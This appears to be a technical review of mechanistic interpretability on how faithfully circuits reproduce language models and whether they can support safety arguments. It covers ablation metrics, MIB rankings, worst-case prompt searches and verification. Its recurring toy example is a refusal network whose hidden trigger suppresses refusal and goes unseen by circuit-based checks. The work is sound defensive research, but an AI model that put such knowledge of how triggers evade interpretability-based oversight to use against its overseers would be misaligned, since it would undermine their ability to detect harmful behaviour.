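No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices. They then varied several of these choices on three published circuits: IOI; Docstring, a circuit in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function; and a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

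The 87 percent faithfulness score for IOI came from ablating nodes with mean values at specific token positions. Other combinations of ablation choices gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and ablating at every position instead of specific ones lowered it. Ablating edges at specific positions, which was closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well over 100 percent. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

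The circuit also scored higher when the name to predict came second in the sentence than when it came first. Rai and colleagues report a similar asymmetry for an automatically found circuit. It scored −0.12 on prompts with the name first, the kind used to find it, and 0.20 on prompts with the name second. Both scores are so low that the circuit explains little in either case.

For the sports circuit, the result depended on the replacement values. With mean values, the fully ablated model scored roughly 33 percent, the same as guessing among three sports. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the fully ablated model and the circuit both scored 0 percent, because those values favor the wrong sport.

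Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit. They demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. In one such model, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had searched with resampling but graded the results against the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods appeared to fail. All three methods scored perfectly when graded against the resampling circuit.

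A faithfulness score can change depending on whether the circuit's result is divided by the model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 0.1 and 10, and the circuit's are 1 and 9. The ratio of the averages is 99 percent, but the average of the two ratios is 545 percent. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual IOI prompts.

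Wu and colleagues have since shown that extreme values like these are mostly harmless. They arise when the model's own effect, the denominator, is close to zero, and on such prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller. In one case, |1 − *F*| was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 for a larger one. This is a good reason to report absolute gaps, which the transfer rule requires anyway. A near-zero denominator less easily explains the spread among typical prompts, where the middle half of the IOI scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

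Later work has also made the tests more uniform, but the underlying problem remains. MIB pairs every prompt with a fixed contrasting prompt, so every method is tested with the same ablation. *CircuitKIT* evaluates each circuit in six ways because relying on a single score can reverse the ranking of methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that circuits can look better than they are because most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected components, not only the edges that the search found.

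The most direct evidence against relying on a faithfulness score comes from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compares pairs of equal-sized circuits on their KL scores and on how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. For the task of predicting later years, any valid year counted as correct. The circuits came from four automated methods on four language-model tasks. With resampling, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. With zero ablation, the range was 37.6 to 44.1 percent, not far from the 50 percent expected by chance.

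Most of these mistakes were small. With resampling, the circuit chosen by score was only 1 or 2 percentage points worse on average. The losses were much larger for some of the hand-edited circuits in the same study, averaging about 25 points with zero ablation on the later-years task. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the ablation, which gives the circuit's components inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals outside the circuit in 100 selected cases, the better circuit received the better score in 96.

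They also tested two well-known circuits on new prompts. The published IOI circuit gave the model's answer 99 percent of the time, and the Docstring circuit did so 34 percent of the time. Miller and colleagues had anticipated the low Docstring figure, writing that an edge-level resampling test might have reduced the discoverers' trust in that circuit. The IOI circuit's 99 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because the 100 test prompts probably included only about one of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on roughly 1 percent of IOI prompts.

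### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced scores with tests that a circuit passes or fails. Let Δ be the circuit's task score minus the model's on a random prompt. The three strictest tests are:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit beats the model about half the time, meaning that the probability of Δ > 0 is within 0.1 of 1/2.
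- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied these tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when the name has appeared before.

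| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the later-years circuit with little effect on faithfulness. All four circuits were still much better than chance. For example, the IOI and later-years circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges.

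No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, but that doesn't settle the matter for a safety argument, because the test has little to do with soundness. It counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit can pass with enormous errors in both directions. A circuit whose harm score is always slightly above the model's would fail, although it can never miss a harm. Passing is also weak evidence of equivalence, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't prove a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test fails to detect a real difference.

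### Rankings on MIB

In the original MIB comparison, the best method on average was EAP-IG-inputs, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients at several points between a prompt and its contrasting prompt. A much slower method that measures each edge's effect exactly did not always score best. It had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may be part of the reason. The method also tests edges one at a time, and removing thousands together can have a quite different effect.

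Methods have since ranked differently on CMD and CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. A method that discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples did especially well on CMD, while an ensemble that averages the edge scores of four methods did best on CPR. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which presents the ensemble, reports average scores of 0.03 on CMD and 1.83 on CPR.

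Papers on newer methods don't all use the same score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient calculation in MIB's two best attribution methods with RelP and measures the results by CMD on Llama 3.1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares its method, MAttr, with others by average CPR. The choice matters because CPR keeps rising as *F* rises above 1, whereas CMD counts the excess as an error.

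The excess can be large. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma-2, so its circuits favor the correct name about three times as strongly as the full model does, averaged over circuit sizes. Whether this matters for safety depends on what *m* measures. If *m* is a harm score, a high CPR comes from keeping components that raise the score and cutting those that lower it, which tends to cause false alarms. If *m* is the model's tendency to refuse, the same search keeps components that support refusal and cuts those that undermine it, including any that let a trigger suppress refusal, even if the test prompts contained that trigger.

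CMD has a different weakness. It hardly depends on how well small circuits perform. Suppose a method's circuits are useless with fewer than 3 percent of the edges and perfect with more. Its CMD would be 0.03, as good as the leading entries. In GPT-2 small, 3 percent is about 975 edges, while ACDC's circuit for later years has 68. A method could therefore rank near the top of the table even if every circuit small enough for a person to read were worthless. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes scores that give small circuits more weight.

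### A perfect score with a missed harm

Averaging causes the most basic problem. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are as follows, and the empty circuit scores 0.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circuit | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The ratio is 100 percent and *F* is 1, although the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts. CMD doesn't reveal these errors either, because it averages over prompts before taking the absolute value. The circuit also satisfies the equivalence criterion, since it scores higher than the model on exactly half the prompts.

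Suppose a harm score above 0 violates the safety property. If the model scores −5 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores −2 on both, each averages −2 and the ratio of the averages is 100 percent. But the model violates the safety property on the second prompt and the circuit doesn't.

KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative. If the two answers in the table are the only possible tokens, the divergence is 0.13 on the first prompt and 0.33 on the second, for an average of 0.23. But a large divergence on a rare prompt can still have little effect on the average.

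KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens that the model rarely produces. Suppose the model opens with a compliant token 1 percent of the time and the circuit 0.01 percent of the time. If they otherwise agree, the divergence is only 0.036. Over a million such requests, the model would comply about 10,000 times, but someone relying on the circuit would expect 100.

A limit on the divergence for every input would be more useful. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence on an input is at most κ, the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to any set of tokens differ by at most √(κ/2). To guarantee a difference of at most 0.001, the divergence has to be at most 0.000002 on every input in *D*.

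The ratio scores are also limited because they cover only the tokens that define the task. Suppose the model gives "Anna" a logit of 10, "Tom" 7 and some forbidden word 12. If the circuit gives them 10, 7 and 5, it reproduces the difference between the names perfectly, but it ranks the forbidden word last of the three, while the model ranks it first. No score for the names can reveal this, so a developer has to measure how much the harm score differs between the model and the circuit.

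### What a random sample can support

Suppose a developer does that, compares circuit and model on 3,000 random prompts, and finds no disagreement about whether the output is harmful. If they disagree on a proportion *p* of all prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

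*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

So the rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million prompts a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million prompts without a disagreement. Typical test sets are far smaller. A perfect result gives a bound of 3 percent on 100 prompts, the number Geng and colleagues used, and almost 6 percent on the 50 prompts in MIB's private test for multiple-choice questions.

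The bound applies only if real use resembles the sample. People who want harmful answers choose prompts to get them and share the ones that work. A prompt that makes up a billionth of the sampled distribution could then make up a large share of actual requests.

Comparing the circuit with the model also requires the developer to run the model on all 3,000 prompts. If someone has proved that the circuit is never harmful, and the two never disagree, then the model wasn't harmful on any of those prompts either. The same formula then bounds the model's rate of harm at 0.1 percent without the circuit. A circuit supported only by random comparisons therefore adds nothing to the statistical case. It can add something only if there is another reason to expect agreement on prompts that nobody has run.

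Sampling can estimate a tolerance that holds for most inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives how many prompts this takes. For example, if the gaps on 1,049 random prompts are sorted from smallest to largest, then with 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of all inputs have a gap no larger than the 1,044th. In the paper's example for the 99.9th percentile at 99.9 percent confidence, 31,236 prompts are needed. The transfer rule requires a bound on the largest gap, which no number of random prompts can give.

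### Looking for the worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that researchers should examine a circuit's worst cases as well as its average. They tested the published circuits for IOI, Docstring and later years on a million pairs, each made up of a prompt and a second prompt that supplied the replacement values. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between model and circuit. The table gives the results when the two prompts matched as closely as in the original studies.

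| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The largest value for IOI is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. One of the worst cases is an ordinary sentence in which Stephen and Jacob are together and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit confidently continues with "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 above that of its next choice.

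When they paired prompts at random, so that the replacement values could also come from a sentence with a different place or object, the mean for IOI rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. They defend this harsher test by arguing that the proposed mechanism for IOI doesn't use the place or the object. But part of the increase may come from the ablation itself, for the reason Geng and colleagues give, so the matched pairs are fairer evidence against the circuit.

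The failures follow some patterns. Of the ten worst matched prompts for IOI, eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the data. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. But all ten prompts also have the same sentence frame, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the object may not fully explain the failures. For Docstring with random pairing, seven of the ten worst cases share a replacement prompt that has a parameter called `file`. The circuit often predicts `file` even though the word isn't in the prompt it is completing.

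The later-years circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer was a valid later year. But its largest divergence was 0.60. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of some set of tokens could then differ between the circuit and the full model by up to 0.55, which is still far from a useful guarantee.

This kind of test can find problems that a behavioural test on the same prompts would miss. The model gave the right name in all ten of the worst IOI cases, so checking its answers would have revealed nothing. Its disagreement with the circuit indicates that something outside the circuit affects the output. For a refusal circuit, a similar disagreement could be an early sign of a trigger, if a prompt that partly resembles the trigger shifts the model's harm score without pushing it over the threshold.

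However, the procedure takes the worst result from a random sample and doesn't search for bad prompts. The million pairs in the random-pairing test came from only 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, all using the original task's wording. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt. The largest gap found is only a lower limit on δ, so the test can refute a claimed tolerance but can't establish one.

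A search designed for safety would look for prompts that maximise *f*(*x*) − *f_C*(*x*), the amount by which the circuit understates the harm, because gaps in the other direction cause only false alarms. KL divergence doesn't distinguish between the two directions. The search could start from the worst prompts in a sample and change one token at a time, keeping each change that increases this difference. It could still miss a two-part trigger if neither part has any effect alone.

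uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also propose using worst cases during circuit discovery. In the toy network, a single prompt with the trigger would be enough for such a method to restore *t*, whereas a method that averages over thousands of prompts might still drop it. But someone has to find that prompt first, unless the tolerance comes from a proof that covers every input in the domain.

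## Circuits that give the right output by a different mechanism

When nobody has proved that a circuit matches the model on every input, the best reason to expect them to agree on an untested prompt is that they compute the answer in the same way. Matching outputs are weak evidence that they do. For example, the functions 2*x* and *x*² agree at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2, so either would look like a perfect substitute for the other on a test set with only those inputs, but at *x* = 10 they give 20 and 100.

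A safety argument can ignore the mechanism if the circuit's harm score is within δ of the model's on all of the input domain *D*, because the transfer rule then applies however the circuit gets its results. The mechanism matters when the tests cover only part of *D* and someone wants to predict the model's behaviour on the rest. It also matters when a developer claims that an edit will remove a behaviour, because the model may have another way to produce it.

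### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

An Anthropic fellow examined this problem in weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits are among the easiest to read, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. Following the method of Gao and colleagues, the fellow trained new models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The results mostly replicated the original finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss, although only two sparse models did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked interpretable.

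The fellow then tried a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran home,", the correct next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Training on stories would not teach a model to do this. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The nonsense task was harder to fit than the real pronoun task, which took about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few. There are about 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so the search can produce a small, accurate circuit that isn't a mechanism the model uses.

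Activations inside the circuits also differed from those in the full models. In the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attended from the last token to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, because pruning had removed everything that determined its attention pattern. The circuit still worked because the nodes that supplied the head's values were active almost only on names. One node in an IOI circuit was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. A node that detected questions in the punctuation circuit didn't detect them in the full model. By contrast, every statement in Reps and Yang's program slices computes the same values as it does in the original program.

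The most serious result for a safety argument concerns new inputs. In the simplified IOI task, the model reads a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first name. The circuit was pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name. On these prompts, a circuit can get the right answer by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. The latter rule is always wrong when both names have the same gender.

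The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her", so it must mostly follow the first rule. The fellow pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the loss limit. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts, so they had met the limit with the wrong rule.

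The replication shows that the pruning method can return a wrong mechanism with a good score, but it doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. The fellow used different tasks and models, and chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The fellow later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. One of the original circuits also correctly predicted errors in its full model, which a circuit with the wrong mechanism would be unlikely to do. A nonsense task is an easy control to run, and other researchers could use one to find out how easily their own methods return wrong mechanisms with good scores.

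### How normalisation can help a small circuit

The fellow suspected that layer normalisation was part of the explanation. Suppose ten components each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the model then divides the residual stream by 10. The normalised signal is 10 / 10 = 1. If a circuit keeps only one of the ten components and little else, the stream is much smaller and the divisor might fall to 1. The normalised signal would then be 1 / 1 = 1, the same as with all ten components.

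To test this, the fellow ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the divisors, and used them in the circuit instead of the circuit's own. In the example, the circuit's signal would fall to 1 / 10 = 0.1. With the divisors frozen this way, the pruned circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts.

On new inputs, in this case same-gender prompts, freezing the divisors gave circuits that did better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The fellow found this surprising and suggested that it could be an accident of the pruning settings, which were tuned once per model and then used for all 100 runs. Freezing still seems the better choice because it stops the circuit from amplifying a weak signal in a way the model doesn't, though it evidently doesn't ensure that the circuit has the right rule.

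### AND, OR and additive combinations

A circuit can also have part of the right mechanism and leave out the rest because it is redundant. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several components can feed into another:

- **AND:** the receiving component has its effect only if all its inputs are intact.
- **OR:** it has its effect if at least one input is intact.
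- **ADDER:** each input contributes its own share.

The run an experiment starts from determines which of these it detects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two procedures. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces a component's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores a component's normal value.

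| Combination of A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output breaks, so A is found | no effect, because B is still corrupted |
| OR | no effect, because B still works | output recovers, so A is found |
| ADDER | output partly breaks | output partly recovers |

Most circuit finders use noising, so they handle OR combinations poorly. A method that estimates each edge's effect separately can miss both A and B. A method that removes edges in turn, like ACDC, can drop the first but must then keep the second. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with optimal faithfulness contains only one edge from each OR combination, so a search for small, faithful circuits removes alternatives by design.

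The safety risk of leaving out a redundant path depends on what the path does. Suppose either path A or path B can make a model behave harmfully, and the two are always active together on the test prompts. A circuit with only A matches the model on every test prompt, but it misses the harm on a new prompt that activates only B. Deleting A from the model also wouldn't remove the harmful behaviour, because B would still cause it. If A and B instead both cause refusal, the circuit produces false alarms, because it complies with prompts that activate only B, which the model refuses.

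Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose running both procedures and searching for a circuit that scores well on the two combined. They tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, later years and a grammar task. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone. Removing them damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size, which suggests that fewer alternatives remained in the rest of the model. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. On IOI, the OR combinations mostly joined components with the same function, and the AND combinations joined components with different functions.

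### Backup components and counterweights

The best-known redundancy in a language model is in the IOI circuit. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate them, other heads take over much of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that these backups are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. It ranks heads by the effect of ablating each in the intact model and measures how well the ranking separates the eight known backups from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This ranking scored 0.60. Ranking heads by how much that effect grew after the three name movers were ablated scored 0.94, but this requires knowing the name movers in advance.

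*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour for whole attention layers, where ablating one increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for individual heads on ordinary training text, although the repair is imperfect and noisy. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

Some of this apparent repair may come from opposition already present in the intact model rather than from dormant backups, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues. Suppose a name mover adds 5 to the correct name's logit and a second head subtracts 40 percent of whatever the first one writes, so that together they add 3. Ablating the name mover also removes the subtraction of 2, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5, as if something had compensated. The difference matters for edits because a true backup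 can keep a behaviour going after the edit, while an opposing head only makes the edited component look less important than it was.

### Testing the steps as well as the output

A stricter test changes something inside both the circuit and the model and checks whether they respond alike. In a toy experiment, researchers compared subcircuits 34 and 44 of a small network, which matched the network equally well on noisy and unusual inputs. They first changed the values of nodes that the network shares with each subcircuit. When the new values were in the normal range, 34 followed the network's response slightly better than 44. When they were extreme, most subcircuits passed, probably because the activation function levels off and hides any differences.

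They then changed nodes that are only in the full network. If a subcircuit is a complete explanation, this should not affect the behaviour. Values in the normal range had little effect, but extreme values changed the behaviour so much that every subcircuit failed. On average, 34 did best, but its lead was too small to be conclusive. The failures would count against a safety argument only if some input in *D* could produce such extreme values.

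#### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a complete hypothesis about how a network works. Suppose the input is three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of those two is, and C is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's activation between those two runs should make no difference. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such swaps at once, choosing at random among those the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

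The test is hard to pass. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, three hypotheses preserved 88, 84 and 72 percent of performance, and the most detailed one did worst. A simple account of induction, the copying of repeated sequences, preserved only 35 percent. Adding more paths for information raised this to 86 percent.

Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong hypothesis. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Redwood Research also warns that a hypothesis may look better if it leaves out a component that inhibits the behaviour. Like ordinary ablation, causal scrubbing can't reveal the trigger in the toy refusal network unless a prompt in the data contains it.

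Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. Like Nanda's team, he recommends judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks.

#### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares a network with an explicit algorithm, step by step. In one example, the algorithm takes two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. It checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and compares the results. A hypothesis about the network assigns a group of neurons to each step.

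On the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm returns "false". If we replace its result for the first pair with the value from a run on (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where the first pair doesn't match, the algorithm has two non-matching pairs and returns "true". If the network works the same way, copying the corresponding neurons' activations from the second run into the first should also change its answer to "true". This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for this task that agrees with the algorithm on every intervention.

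In the same framework, an ordinary circuit test has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the rest of the network is ablated. No variable represents an intermediate step, so a circuit can pass even when its nodes do something different from the model's nodes.

A causal abstraction test can also be too easy to pass, because the researcher chooses how activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible correspondence can map any network to any algorithm, so passing the test with one is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. With a circuit, a natural restriction is to match each component to the same component in the model.

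#### The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that replaces a program's exact values with simpler ones. They divide both the network and its explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the explanation's terms, and another translates back. Their four axioms each allow an error on at most a proportion ε of inputs:

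1. **Prefix equivalence:** after any number of steps, the explanation run from the start has the same intermediate result as the network.
2. **Component equivalence:** given the network's own result from the previous step, each step of the explanation produces the network's next result.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the network's first steps with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged.
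4. **Component replaceability:** replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

The axioms about single steps don't make the others redundant, because errors can add up across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 1 percent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on 20 percent. With 100 such steps, it could be wrong on every input.

For a circuit, the translation can leave activations unchanged. The first axiom then requires every component to behave as it does in the model, apart from small numerical differences. The circuits in the replication would fail this requirement. However, Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from random inputs, so a circuit that passes could still fail in rare cases, as it could after passing an output test.

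#### Ablating some parts and not others

A commenter on the replication suggests another remedy, because a search over a large graph can find components that matter but cancel one another in just the way needed for the right answer, and then ablate them together. The commenter proposes ablating only some of the components outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging set. If the components outside the circuit are irrelevant, the output should stay the same whichever of them are ablated.

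Suppose two components outside the circuit add +5 and −5 to the output. Ablating both changes nothing, but ablating only the first shifts the output by 5 and reveals that the two cancel.

The objection is that an adversary can make a good circuit fail. If 1,000 irrelevant components each randomly add or subtract 0.01 on a given prompt, ablating them all typically changes the output by about 0.3. An adversary that ablates only the roughly 500 positive ones can change it by 5. The commenter replies that the adversary should have to choose one set of components for a whole batch of prompts. The components that are positive on one prompt are a random mix of positive and negative on the next, so ablating a fixed set of 500 typically changes the output by only about 0.2. This restriction seems sensible, but a safety test should still measure the result on the worst prompt in the batch, not only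 the average.

A circuit can be good enough for a safety argument and still fail a fair adversary's test. If the components that write +5 and −5 cancel on every input in *D*, the circuit without them matches the model exactly and δ is 0. It fails the test because it describes the model incompletely. That failure matters if a developer plans to edit one of the two components, but it is irrelevant to whether the unedited model is safe. If the cancellation has only been observed on test prompts, however, the failure is a good reason to doubt that δ stays small on other inputs.

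### Is there one right circuit?

These tests can all reject a circuit, but several different circuits may pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to examine exhaustively. In one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

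The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. They acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models.

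In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that work under zero ablation, penalising overlap with those already found. Two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the correct name every time but shared only 96 edges. Across 20 such searches, the circuits had only 11 edges in common.

They also found a circuit of three edges that chose the correct name 86.7 percent of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent, worse than guessing. Restoring one edge after removing all three made almost no difference. The model needs any two of the three edges, so the pattern is neither AND nor OR. Testing the edges one at a time would miss all of them, whether by removing each from the intact model or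 by restoring each after removing all three.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Their results suggest that these mechanisms are not independent copies. The second of the two large circuits works when everything else is ablated, but when only the first is removed, the model's accuracy falls to 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges remain.

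Some of the variety may also come from the search, as it did with the nonsense task. Choosing between two names is an easy requirement to satisfy. Using a different method, Chen, Jin and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to perform well on IOI, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. The stricter criterion reduced the variety but still allowed very different circuits.

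It may be possible to compare mechanisms without describing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) creates variants of two models by altering components outside their circuits. If the models use the same algorithm, the internal representations of one model's variants should be about as similar to the other model's as to their own model's. On IOI, the resulting score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. This method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But it relies on a circuit to decide which components are safe to alter, so an incomplete circuit could make the scores misleading.

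A safety argument needs only one circuit with a proven tolerance, even if many other circuits would also work. Having several can help test a claimed tolerance. If two circuits are both within δ of the model on some input, their scores on that input differ by at most 2δ. If they differ by more, at least one of the claimed tolerances is wrong, and we can find this out without running the full model. In the replication, the 77 circuits that passed on opposite-gender prompts would have disagreed widely on same-gender prompts, which would have shown that those inputs needed checking. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all the circuits may have left out the same component.

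## Proving that a circuit agrees with the model over a set of inputs

Neural network verification can establish a tolerance, at least for small networks, which no number of sampled prompts can do. A verifier tries to prove that no input in a region leads to a forbidden output. The region might be all images that differ from a given image by at most 0.01 in each pixel. It contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier computes bounds instead of trying them all. From the range of each input it derives a range for each neuron in the first layer, then in the second, and so on to the output. These ranges are often too wide because the calculation doesn't fully account for how values depend on one another. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier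 splits the problem, for instance into a case where some ReLU is on and a case where it is off, and bounds each case separately. The verifier eventually finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### Varying the input and varying the replacement values

Hadad and colleagues use verification to compare a circuit with its model, and they define two kinds of agreement. In the first, the replacement values α outside the circuit stay fixed while the input varies. A circuit *C* is input-robust on a region *Z* with tolerance δ if

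‖*f_C*(*z* | *C̄* = α) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* in *Z*.

In their experiments, *Z* consists of small boxes around a few reference inputs *x*₁, …, *x_k*. The second definition fixes the inputs and varies the replacement values. A circuit is patching-robust if

‖*f_C*(*x_j* | *C̄* = α) − *f*(*x_j*)‖ ≤ δ for every reference input *x_j* and every reachable α,

where α is reachable if the components outside the circuit take those values together when the full model runs on some input in *Z*.

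Only input robustness transfers a safety property from the circuit to the model. It provides the tolerance that the transfer rule needs over the input domain *Z*, provided that the gap is measured in the harm score. Patching robustness concerns only the reference inputs, and anyone can run the model on those directly. It can also be very easy to satisfy. If *Z* contains a single input, the replacement values are the model's own values on that input, so even an empty circuit matches the model exactly. Patching robustness does provide evidence that a good match doesn't depend on a lucky choice of replacement values.

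In the toy refusal network, with *r* = ReLU(*s* − *t*) and *y* = *s* − *r*, what a verifier can prove depends on the región of inputs it checks. Suppose *s* and *t* can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the circuit sets the trigger *t* to 0. The circuit always outputs 0, while the model outputs the smaller of *s* and *t*. If the region only includes values of *t* below 0.1, the verifier can prove that the gap is at most 0.1, but this proof doesn't cover prompts with the trigger. If the region includes every combination of *s* and *t*, the proof fails and the verifier can return the counterexample *s* = 1, *t* = 1, which exposes the trigger even though no test prompt contained it.

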